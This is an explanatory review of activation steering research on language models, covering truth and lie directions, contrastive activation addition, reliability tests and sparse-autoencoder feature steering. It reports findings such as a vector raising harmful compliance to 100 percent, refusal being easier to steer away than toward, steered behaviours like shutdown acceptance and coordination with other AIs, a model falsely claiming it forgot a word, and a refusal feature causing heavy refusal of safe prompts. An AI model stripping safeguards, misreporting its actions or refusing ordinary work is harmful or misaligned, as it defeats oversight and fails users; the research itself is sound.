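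Manipulation experiments show that a direction affects a model's behavior, but not that the direction is labeled correctly. Adding a "happiness" vector to LLaMA-2-Chat-13B raised its compliance with 500 harmful instructions from 0 to 100 percent, while adding a "sadness" vector left it at 0. Zou and colleagues compare this to people being more agreeable in a good mood. Alternatively, cheerful replies in the training data may have nearly always been helpful, so that the vector also encoded willingness to comply.

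### Does the model know the truth?

The paper's most ambitious claim concerns TruthfulQA. In the version Zou and colleagues used, each question has several possible answers, only one of which is true. They compared three ways of using the model to choose an answer. Standard scoring picks the answer whose text the model gives the highest probability. The rating method has the model rate how truthful each answer is, on a seven-step scale from "Very low" to "Very high", and averages the ratings, weighted by their probabilities. LAT picks the answer with the highest score along a truthfulness direction.

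They fitted that direction three times, each on different examples: 50 science questions from another test, five examples that the 13-billion-parameter model generated, and six sample questions that come with TruthfulQA, each with a true and a false answer.

| Method | 7B | 13B | 70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scoring | 31.0% | 35.9% | 29.9% | 32.3% |
| Asking for a rating | 32.2% | 50.3% | 59.2% | 47.2% |
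| LAT, science questions | 55.0% | 49.6% | 65.9% | 56.8% |
| LAT, model-written examples | 58.9% | 53.1% | 69.8% | 60.6% |
| LAT, sample questions | 58.2% | 54.2% | 69.8% | 60.7% |

Zou and colleagues conclude that the models have a consistent internal concept of truth, and that the low standard scores are largely due to dishonesty, meaning that the models know the right answer but give another. They define an honest model as one that asserts what it believes, whether or not the belief is correct. Their conclusion therefore holds only if the direction shows what the model believes and standard scoring shows what it asserts.

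Standard scoring is a poor measure of what a model would assert. It selects the answer that is most likely as text, and a popular misconception may be more likely than a careful correction. Adding up log-probabilities also penalises every extra token, which favours a short falsehood over a longer, qualified truth. The 70-billion-parameter model's score rose from 29.9 to 59.2 percent when the researchers asked it to rate the answers, and reading its activations added 7 to 11 points more. Most of what looked like hidden knowledge in that model could therefore be elicited by asking. The case for hidden knowledge is much stronger in the 7-billion-parameter model, where asking barely helped and LAT added more than 20 points.

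The evidence that the direction tracks belief is mixed. A direction fitted on science questions also worked on questions about popular misconceptions, so it can't just be measuring how familiar an answer sounds. But Zou and colleagues also added a misleading hint, in which the user suggests a randomly chosen rating and asks what the model thinks. This table shows TruthfulQA accuracy without and with the hint, using directions fitted on science questions.

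| Method | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a rating | 32.2% → 27.3% | 50.3% → 39.5% | 59.2% → 48.2% |
| LAT at the last token | 53.9% → 37.9% | 49.7% → 37.8% | 64.3% → 58.1% |
| LAT at the token "truth" | 52.0% → 49.2% | 56.8% → 56.2% | 69.5% → 63.1% |

A random guess gives no information about which answer is true, yet LAT at the last token, the default, lost 30 percent of its accuracy on the smallest model, while asking the model for a rating lost 15 percent. The direction at that token seems to partly track the rating the model is about to give. Zou and colleagues say that LAT is less affected by misleading prompts than asking is. This holds for the largest model and for the token "truth", but not for the default token in the two smaller models. People's beliefs can also shift when someone makes a suggestion, so the drop doesn't rule out belief, but it does show that the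 supposed belief depends a good deal on which token is read.

Zou and colleagues designed the control experiments to show that the model uses this information. They contrasted "Give a truthful answer" with "Give an untruthful answer" on ordinary instruction data and used the result to push the models towards honesty. They then measured TruthfulQA accuracy with standard scoring.

| Control method | 7B | 13B |
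|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Variant of ActAdd | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| LoRRA | 42.3% | 47.5% |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |

The contrast vector's gain of 18 points on the larger model is impressive, especially since prompting for truthfulness reportedly did not help. But this experiment used directions for being told to answer truthfully, while the earlier one used directions for judging whether an answer is true. Success with the first kind does not show that the model relies on the second when it answers. The fixed reading vector, the closest counterpart to a LAT direction, closed only a small part of the gap on the 7-billion-parameter model.

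Greenblatt suggests a more modest reading of the honesty results. The detector may respond to lying anywhere in the text, and steering may work by making the model act as if the text already contained lies, so that it continues in the same way. Neither would require the model to represent that it is about to lie. Some of the paper's own examples fit this reading. Its lie detector also responded when the model discussed the consequences of a lie, and a similar detector for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the immorality detector may not reliably track intent.

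The TruthfulQA results show that LLaMA-2-Chat's activations contain information about which answers are true, and that standard scoring misses much of it. To show that this information is a belief, researchers would need a direction that stays accurate across topics and wordings, and whose removal changes the model's answers. Generalisation was still a problem for truth directions in 2025, according to *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, a survey published that year by Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues.

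## Averaging over many pairs, and tests of reliability, 2023 to 2025

In December 2023, Nina Panickssery (cited in many papers as Rimsky) and colleagues published contrastive activation addition (CAA), which averages over hundreds of pairs of prompts, whereas ActAdd uses a single pair. CAA became a standard form of difference-in-means steering, and several groups then tested its reliability.

### One letter of difference

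Each contrast pair in CAA comes from a multiple-choice question with two answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that shows the opposite. For corrigibility, which means willingness to be corrected or changed by people, one question asks whether the model consents to speaking in more slang, and A is the answer that consents. The researchers run the model on the question twice, once with "A" at the end and once with "B". They record the activations at the two letters, subtract one from the other, and average the differences over all the questions. To steer, they multiply this average by a coefficient and add it to the activations at every token after the user's prompt.

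The two texts in a pair are identical up to the answer letter, so topic, length and wording don't contribute to the difference between their activations. The letter determines which answer the text gives. When Rimsky and colleagues let the model continue writing after a letter, it typically justified that answer, even if it would not normally have given it. The activation at the letter therefore plausibly contains some preparation for the behaviour.

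It also contains the letter itself, which is why the positions of the answers must be balanced. Let b be the part of the difference due to the behaviour, and a the part due to reading "A" instead of "B". A pair contributes b + a if the matching answer is A, and b − a if it is B. If a share p of the matching answers are A, the average is

v = b + (2p − 1)·a

Suppose the answer that shows the behavior is labelled "A" in a share p of the pairs and "B" in the rest. The effect of the letter cancels out of the average when p is 50 percent. If p is 70 percent, the vector is b + 0.4a, where b is the direction for the behavior and a is the difference in activations between answering "A" and answering "B". Adding this vector would also push the model towards answering "A" to any question.

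The answer letter is easy to find in the activations at any layer. But when Rimsky and colleagues plotted the activations in two dimensions, the answers separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the model. For refusal in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the separation first appeared at layer 10.

### Seven behaviours

Rimsky and colleagues tested seven behaviours on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, using 290 to 1,000 questions to build each vector and 50 others to test it. They tried every layer with coefficients of −1 and 1. For all the behaviours, the best layer was around 13 of 32 in the smaller model and usually 14 or 15 of 40 in the larger one.

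They also compared the vectors with system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation. This table shows the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter model assigned to the answer matching each behaviour. "Prompt" means a system prompt written to elicit the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | Unsteered | Vector added | Prompt only | Prompt and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
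| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| "Survival instinct" | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

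Adding the vector raised six of the seven scores, and on five behaviours the vector and the prompt together did better than either alone. The vector alone did better than the prompt on four behaviours and worse on three. The prompts were one sentence long, and Rimsky and colleagues acknowledge that better ones might exist.

Adding the vector for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, lowered the sycophancy score from 0.63 to 0.60, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.56. With 50 questions, a drop of 0.03 could be noise, but there is no sign of the intended increase. The vector slightly increased sycophancy in free-form answers from the 7-billion-parameter model, where GPT-4's rating rose from 0.58 to 1.26 out of 10.

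The label "survival instinct" is misleading because the increase from 0.35 to 0.63 apparently reflects greater willingness to be shut down. The system prompt for this behaviour describes a model that is happy to be turned off, and GPT-4 was instructed to give the highest rating to answers that accept shutdown. With the vector added, the model invited the user to unplug it.

### Cost, fine-tuning and side effects

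Building a CAA vector took less than five minutes on one GPU, while fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on the same questions took about ten minutes on two. CAA therefore used at most a quarter of the GPU time, though neither method needs much compute at this scale.

Fine-tuning usually had a larger effect than adding the vector. On free-form answers, it scored higher for five of the seven behaviours, including corrigibility (6.49 against 4.70 out of 10). The refusal vector had almost no effect on these answers, with ratings of 4.60 when subtracted and 4.62 when added. For three behaviours, the vector could push a fine-tuned model further in both directions.

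Rimsky and colleagues suggest that CAA may generalise better than fine-tuning. They cite sycophancy, where the effect of fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions did not carry over to free text. But the model fine-tuned to be sycophantic picked the sycophantic answer on only 44 percent of the held-out multiple-choice questions, which is worse than guessing. It had not learned the behaviour, so its free-text results are poor evidence about generalisation. Rimsky and colleagues also did not optimise the fine-tuning settings, which probably favours CAA.

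To check for side effects, Rimsky and colleagues used MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, rewritten so that each question had two options. The unsteered 13-billion-parameter model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63, and the steered versions gave it between 0.57 and 0.65. They conclude that steering does not significantly affect performance. This is fair for most of the vectors, but guessing scores 0.5, so the fall to 0.57 when they subtracted the hallucination vector removed almost half of the model's advantage over chance. Someone might well subtract that vector in practice.

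In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested the same seven behaviours on four models with explicit limits on lost accuracy. Raj chose the strongest coefficient that stayed within the limit on one set of questions, then tested it on new ones. With a limit of one percentage point on each of three benchmarks, 37.5 percent of the settings still both steered the behaviour and met the limit, compared with 72.7 percent when the limit was three points. The one-point test is strict because the whole margin of error had to fit within the limit, and each benchmark had at most 1,500 questions. Random vectors and vectors built from shuffled labels steered much less, so the effects depend on the direction that CAA finds.

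Losses may be larger on harder tasks. Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, cite an experiment in which steering in some cases worsened answers to complex questions as much as halving the model's training compute would. They criticize many steering papers for not measuring such losses or for using measures that understate them.

### Inputs pushed the wrong way

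Steering can work on average and still backfire on many inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured CAA's effect on each input separately, using 40 datasets and two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each question, they subtracted the model's score for the other answer letter from its score for the letter that matches the behaviour, at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. They fitted a straight line to these differences and called its slope the steerability. If the slope is negative, adding the vector makes the behaviour less likely, and they call the input anti-steerable.

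Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and in several of them almost half the inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that steering had the opposite of its intended effect. For some behaviours, such as preferring immediate reward, the inputs fell into two clusters, one of which could be anti-steerable. Other behaviours hardly responded to steering. A poor choice of layer does not seem to explain these results, since repeating the layer search on the worst datasets nearly always gave the same best layer.

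Part of the variation came from the answer letters, A and B. Tan and colleagues had balanced which letter marked the matching answer, but the vectors still worked better with one letter than with the other, and the favoured letter differed between datasets. Suppose a vector adds 0.5 to the score of the matching answer and 1 to the score of "B". The matching answer's score minus the other answer's then rises by 1.5 when the matching answer is B and falls by 0.5 when it is A. Over a balanced dataset, the average effect is +0.5, but half the inputs move the wrong way. Balancing removes the letter from the average activation, but it does not guarantee that later layers respond to the vector in the same way under both letters. In many datasets, the letters and the choice between "Yes" and "No" left much of the variation unexplained.

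*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on 36 datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering moved about a third of inputs in the wrong direction, and the share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across datasets. These figures count any drop in the gap between the scores, however small, so the share of answers that changed for the worse may be much lower.

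They also tried to improve the vectors with better examples. They compared seven formats, some of which added an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, or five worked examples of it. All seven worked on average, and none was clearly best. Different formats could produce very different vectors for the same behaviour, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. A behaviour that was hard to steer with one format was usually hard to steer with the others.

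### New prompts and free text

Tan and colleagues tested whether steering vectors still work when the prompt changes. They added instructions for or against the behaviour, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans", and steered with vectors made without those instructions. Across datasets, steerability with and without the instructions had a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, where 1 would mean that the datasets kept the same order. Steering was weaker on average with the added instructions, particularly for Qwen.

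*A Sober Look* considers this encouraging, because a quick test in a few contexts can show whether a vector is likely to work more widely. But Tan and colleagues also found that vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both. This is a problem because people often want steering to produce behaviour the model would not otherwise show.

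Adding a sentence before a familiar kind of question is also a mild change. *A Sober Look* criticises the field's reliance on multiple-choice tests. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) asked a model steered towards corrigibility whether it authorised a change to a more formal tone. It agreed when it could choose between A and B, but when they removed the options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. Rimsky and colleagues print an answer to the same open question in which their steered model does authorise the change, but a single example in either direction is weak evidence.

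In their main test, which was more systematic, Pres and colleagues had GPT-4 write continuations of 50 open-ended prompts per behaviour, some matching the behaviour and some not. They then measured how steering changed the likelihood of each, focusing on cases where the unsteered model's preference for the matching text was weakest. Subtracting CAA's hallucination vector made truthful text slightly more likely and false text less likely, though Li and colleagues' inference-time intervention did better. The corrigibility vector made non-corrigible text less likely without making corrigible text more likely, and the vector for immediate reward made both kinds of text less likely. These results are weaker than the multiple-choice ones, but the test is also flawed, because Llama 2 might express a behaviour in quite different words from GPT-4's. The persona vectors of 2025 avoided the multiple-choice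 format by using activations from the model's own free-form answers.

### What predicts success

Tan and colleagues found that datasets that worked well for Llama tended to work well for Qwen too, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Steerability therefore seems to depend more on the behaviour and its examples than on the model. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues found two properties of the examples that could explain this.

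The first is how well the pairs agree. Suppose one pair gives the difference (3,1) and another gives (3,−1). The average is (3,0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. If the differences are instead (1,3) and (1,−3), the average is (1,0), but the similarity is only 0.32, so the vector describes neither pair well. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

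The other property is how well the positive and negative activations separate along the steering vector. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues measured this with the discriminability index:

d′ = |m₁ − m₂| / √((s₁² + s₂²)/2)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average positions of the two groups along the vector, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 4 apart and both standard deviations are 1, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If both standard deviations are 4 instead, d′ is 1 and the groups overlap heavily. Steering worked better where d′ was high.

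Later work extended this to other models. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested six newer models on 38 datasets. They divided the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance within the two groups, and this ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models for a different measure, which is high when the concept's direction aligns with the model's output. Researchers can therefore use activations to make a useful forecast of steerability before they steer a model.

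It is less clear why some examples give poor vectors, but a shortage of data is not usually the reason. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that for most datasets, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500. Braun's explanation is that adding one constant vector is too simple for behaviours that the model does not represent along a single direction.

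Poor separation does not show this, though it may be true of some behaviours. Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial activations in which the concept was a single direction by design, with other concepts mixed in as noise. Their ratio was low when the difference in means did not recover that direction. The same could happen in a real model if the examples are noisy or the pairs differ in several ways.

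Agreement between pairs also does not guarantee that steering will work. In Braun's experiments, contrasting instructions made the pairs agree much more closely, so ten pairs were enough for a stable vector on most datasets, but steering worked no better. This is probably because every pair contained the same two instructions, so some of the agreement came from the instructions rather than the behaviour.

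### Larger models

Most of these tests used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, a paper accepted at a 2025 workshop, applied CAA to the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. The effect on refusal shrank as the models grew. They fitted the curve

y = 0.081 + 2.4·e^(−0.42x)

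where x is the number of parameters in billions and y is the largest effect at any layer. This gives about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08 for the three models. A curve with three adjustable numbers can fit three points like these almost perfectly whatever the true relationship is, so it is no guide to other sizes. Even the simple decline rests on one behaviour in one family of models.

Larger models might just need a larger coefficient, a possibility that Ali and colleagues leave to future work. They might also stay coherent at larger coefficients. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) compared Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and found that the smaller model's text lost coherence much faster under steering.

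Ali and colleagues also found that steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it in all three models. They suggest that safety training had already pushed refusal close to its maximum, leaving more room to reduce it than to increase it.

### When some of the behaviour is already present

CAA adds the same vector whether the model is about to refuse or to comply. In the earlier example, the steering vector (3,0,0) raises an activation's first number from 1, the average without the behaviour, to 4, the average with it. If the first number is already 4, steering raises it to 7, well above the average with the behaviour. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) addresses this problem by trying to predict whether a steering attempt will succeed before the model finishes its answer.

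Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, correct the activation instead. Their method removes whatever the activation already has along the steering vector, puts back the average level from the negative examples, and then adds the chosen amount of the vector. In the example, a coefficient of 0 sets the first number to 1 and a coefficient of 1 sets it to 4, whatever it was before. The starting level matters because zero doesn't necessarily mean that a behaviour is absent. In one model, RWKV, simply projecting out the refusal direction produced gibberish, while the corrected version produced normal text. ("Affine" describes a linear function with a constant added, which here is the starting level.)

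They tested the affine method on refusal in ten models. With ordinary CAA at a coefficient of 0, which changes nothing, Llama 3 8B answered a question about changing careers and refused to help build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. With the affine method, it complied with both requests at 0 and refused both at 1. Control was imperfect and worked best with coefficients slightly below 0 and above 1.

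Such complete control is not always desirable. A model is not usefully safer for refusing to give career advice, and Marshall and colleagues note that ordinary addition may be better for someone who only wants to make a behaviour more likely. The correction also depends on having a good direction, because setting a vector's level precisely will not make it track the behaviour if it mostly tracks the position of the answer.

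## Steering with sparse-autoencoder features, 2024

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seemed to avoid the unintended differences that contrast vectors pick up. Their sparsity penalty favours features that each respond to something fairly specific, so a developer could in principle find the feature for a behaviour in a catalogue and strengthen or weaken it without affecting much else.

### Why researchers turned to SAEs

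In October 2023, Anthropic researchers used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find interpretable features in a one-layer transformer, a model far too small to be useful. It was unclear whether the method would work on a large model, and scaling it up became a priority for Anthropic's interpretability team and one of two main goals for the team at Google DeepMind. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) write in *Gemma Scope* that training a full set of SAEs cost too much for most researchers outside industry, so they released theirs publicly.

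Templeton and colleagues published the main scaling result in May 2024. They trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. About 65 percent of the features in the largest SAE never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million that did.

Some of these features reflected distinctions that the designer of a contrast vector could easily miss. One responded to a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and other programming errors, so it seemed to represent mistakes in code rather than typos. Features were less specific when weakly active. The strongest activations of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge nearly all occurred on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occurred on references to other bridges and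 tourist attractions.

### Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge

When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature, they added the SAE's reconstruction error back afterwards. Suppose the activation is (4,2,1) and the SAE reconstructs it as (3,2,0), leaving an error of (1,0,1). A feature with decoder vector (1,0,0) and activation 3 supplies the first number in the reconstruction. Clamping it to 30 changes the reconstruction to (30,2,0), and adding the error gives (31,2,1). Without the error, the model would continue from (30,2,0) and lose information unrelated to the feature. Even clamping the feature to its existing value of 3 would then change the activation to (3,2,0).

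Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature at every token. They usually had to clamp it to values outside the range observed in the SAE's training data to get interesting effects. They suspect this is because a concept normally activates several related features together, while they changed only one.

When Anthropic set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic let the public talk to this version, called Golden Gate Claude. The company ended the demonstration after 24 hours, according to dlouapre, a developer who later tried to reproduce it with Llama 3.1 8B. By then, people had shared many of the conversations on social media.

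Clamping the code-error feature to 3 times its maximum activation made Claude invent an error message for correct code. Clamping it to −5 times the maximum made Claude predict what faulty code would have printed without the bug. An addition feature, clamped to 5 times its maximum, made Claude report that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returned 3. The researchers had interpreted these features from the texts that activated them, so the matching effects on behaviour were evidence that the interpretations were right. But they had picked the examples by hand, so these results are weak evidence of how often steering with a feature would work.

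### The argument about baselines

*EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024) criticised the work on the day it appeared. Casper had made ten predictions about it two weeks earlier, and judged that only the three easiest had come true. In Casper's view, the work had shown that SAEs could find safety-relevant features, but not that they could find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as other methods could. Casper wanted researchers to choose a set of edits in advance, make them with an SAE, and compare the results with those of fine-tuning, ordinary steering and other methods. One commenter asked for a simpler test of whether clamping the sycophancy features changed scores on sycophancy benchmarks.

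In an appendix, Templeton and colleagues made a small comparison between steering with features and steering with differences in means, using seven cases in which the feature had worked. They built a difference-in-means vector for each case, usually from the one or two positive and negative examples they had used to find the feature, and tuned its strength by hand. The vectors steered about as well as the features in two cases, gender bias and agreement, but failed in the other five, which included secrecy, sycophancy and code errors.

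This comparison favours SAEs because the researchers selected cases where the feature already worked and built each contrast vector from only a handful of texts, whereas Rimsky and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs. The experiment does show that a trained dictionary can make one or two examples more useful, because they only have to identify a direction that the SAE has already learned from far more data. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that with more examples, contrast vectors might match or beat features.

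Google DeepMind's team had already rebuilt some of Turner and colleagues' steering vectors from SAE features. Some of the rebuilt vectors steered better than the originals, but in other cases the team struggled to improve on them.

The main defence of the Anthropic work was that it had a different aim. Templeton and colleagues wanted to check that features had the effects their interpretations implied, and they expected SAEs to be useful mainly for finding concepts that nobody had thought to specify. A commenter on Casper's post added that steering with such features might avoid some failures of training on human feedback.

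This is a fair reply to the demand for better steering scores, since an SAE could be worth training for discovery alone. But the researchers' example of an unforeseen concept is not a very strong case for steering. When they asked Claude to forget a word, it claimed to have done so, which is impossible. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the answer, and clamping it to twice its maximum made Claude reveal the word and admit that it could not forget. The researchers say they might not have predicted this feature. However, clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer, and most people would have tried honesty first.

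### Side effects on bias and politics

Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic ran larger tests that October for *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). They chose 29 features related to social bias and political ideology in Claude 3 Sonnet and steered each one at nine strengths from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, held up fairly well between −5 and 5 for all 29 features and fell sharply beyond that range. Results on PubMedQA, a test of medical questions, were similar.

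Within that range, steering clearly changed the model's answers. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, while a feature for left-wing ideology lowered that share by 47 points. Two features related to neutrality reduced bias in all nine categories of BBQ, a benchmark that tests for stereotyped answers. Setting one of them, "Multiple perspectives and balance", to 5 lowered the age bias score by 17 percent and the overall bias score by about 3 percent without reducing accuracy on the benchmark.

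The side effects were harder to predict. The anti-abortion feature raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature specifically about immigration changed it by only 3.9. A feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" increased gender bias by 10 percent and age bias by 13 percent. This is partly because the labels came from the texts that activate each feature. A biased remark and a criticism of gender bias share a subject, so a label based on that subject may not predict whether steering will increase or reduce bias.

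Durmus and colleagues did not test contrast vectors, so their results cannot show whether SAE features have fewer side effects than contrast vectors do. In a preliminary experiment on the political questions, prompts influenced answers about as much as the features did, in both intended and unintended ways. This is disappointing for a method that was supposed to be precise. However, the test was small, and steering applied to the user's question as well as Claude's answer, which may have made the features less precise.

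### What steering refusal cost

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues found that steering damaged a smaller model, Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, much more. They wanted the model to refuse harmful requests more often, and trained an SAE with 24,576 features on its sixth layer. To find a feature for refusal, they asked the model how to make a Molotov cocktail and recorded which features were active while it refused. Fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens. The researchers clamped these candidates on 250 prompts and chose the one that increased refusals most consistently.

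The table compares two clamp values with a system prompt instructing the model to consider safety. The refusal rates are for WildGuard, a set of ordinary and adversarial prompts. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. The multi-turn attacks are attempts to draw harmful answers from the model over a conversation.

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Multi-turn attacks that succeed | MMLU | GSM8K |
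|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 55.9% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 29.4% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 42.7% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 32.6% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Clamping the feature stopped far more single harmful requests than the prompt did. But with the feature clamped at 12, the model refused most safe requests and lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing on MMLU, where a guess is right 25 percent of the time. The prompt stopped more of the multi-turn attacks than either clamp and barely affected accuracy. However, it led to more refusals of the safe prompts in XSTest, which are harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. The model refused 55 percent of them with the prompt and 36 percent with the feature clamped at 10.

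O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's benchmark answers, so refusals do not explain its lower scores. The model gave more wrong answers, and on MMLU it picked option C far more often than the others. The problem was not specific to safety features, since a feature for Western philosophy also lowered accuracy, in some cases by more than the refusal feature did. It also led the model to credit Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. On Llama 3.1 8B, clamping a refusal feature raised refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts from 60 to 80 percent and lowered MMLU accuracy from 68 to 59 percent.

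These results show that changing a single SAE feature is not automatically a precise intervention. O'Brien and colleagues did not test contrast vectors on the same task, so the results don't show that SAE features are worse. A larger SAE might have had a more specific refusal feature. Steering only when a classifier flags the prompt as risky would leave most ordinary requests unaffected.

### Choosing a vector by its effects

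Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, suggest one reason for the unexpected effects. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, steering with a feature that is active on the names of months made the model write years. The feature turned out to respond only to months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year often comes next. Steering with a feature for the word "say" made the model write "hello" more often. A feature that detects one thing may help the model predict another, so the texts that activate it can be a poor guide to its effect when used for steering.

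Their solution was to use the SAE to measure the effects of steering. They steered the model with a vector, had it write 896 short texts, and ran those texts back through the model and the SAE. Subtracting the average feature activations for unsteered texts from those for steered texts gave a list of effects, one number per feature. They collected such lists for 50,000 vectors and fitted a linear formula that predicts the effects of any steering vector x:

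predicted effects = xM + b

Here M is a matrix and b is a list of effects that the formula predicts for every vector. To target feature j, they used

s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

For a steering vector of a given length, the formula predicts that the direction of column Mⱼ will increase feature j the most. The second term counteracts changes that any steering tends to cause. The method is called SAE-targeted steering (SAE-TS).

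Chalnev and colleagues compared it with adding the feature's decoder vector and with a version of CAA. The models continued the words "I think" on nine topics. GPT-4o-mini rated how well each text fitted the topic and how coherent it was, and the researchers rescaled both ratings to between 0 and 1 and multiplied them. The table gives each method's score at its best coefficient.

| Model | Topic | CAA | SAE feature | SAE-TS |
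|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | London | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Weddings | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Christianity | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Average of all nine | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-2-9B | London | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Weddings | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Christianity | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Average of all nine | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

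CAA beat the plain SAE feature on seven of the nine topics in the smaller model. In the larger model, CAA had a slightly higher average, though the SAE feature did better on five topics. This was an early sign that CAA, which takes less compute, could compete with SAE steering on the same task.

SAE-TS had the best average in both models, but its lead in the larger one depends on a few topics. In that model, SAE-TS and CAA each scored higher on four topics and roughly tied on anger. Without London, weddings and praise, CAA's average would be slightly higher than SAE-TS's, at 0.30 against 0.28. The judge may also have rated SAE-TS a little too highly. The second term in SAE-TS makes the model use more proper nouns, and Chalnev and colleagues suspect that this could raise the coherence rating without making the text more coherent.

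The method is also limited to the features in the SAE's dictionary. The SAE for the larger model had no feature specific to London, so the researchers had to combine features for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom.

### Stopping regular expressions

The more favourable results for SAE steering came from narrow tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* (2024) reports that SAE features worked as well as features learned with labels when the task was to identify who receives something in a sentence.

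Adam Karvonen and colleagues worked on a more practical problem in *Sieve*, a post from December 2024. The company Benchify used language models to write fuzz tests, which check software by feeding it many varied inputs. Benchify did not want the tests to contain regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, but the models kept using them. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks recounts that the company had already tried better prompts and had asked a second model to rewrite the answers. The prompt was so long that fixing one problem in it tended to cause another.

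Karvonen and colleagues used SAE features to detect regular expressions and steer the model away from them. Their code computes the activations of the chosen features and shifts the model's activations along the decoder vectors by a corresponding amount. This correction has little effect where the features are inactive, which may be why it had few side effects. The SAEs took little compute to train because they only had to cover code. Tilde Research's page for the SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B, *sieve_coding*, reports a training time of about nine hours on an A100 GPU.

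The SAE features used in this method did better than linear probes that the group trained on data it had put together itself. Marks says this is partly because clean examples are hard to collect. Code with regular expressions differs from code without them in many other ways, so a probe or contrast vector can easily pick up the wrong difference. Marks thought that, if the result held up, it would be the first known use of SAEs on a problem that someone had come across in practice.

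Marks also doubted how general the advantage was. Someone skilled at generating synthetic data might produce examples good enough for a probe to perform better, and Marks put the chance that the group had been unlucky with its probe data at about 30 percent. Larger models might follow the original instructions without any steering. In the discussion, others pointed out that regular expressions are easy to detect in finished code, so the company could perhaps discard and regenerate any block containing one. One of them urged the group to test this.

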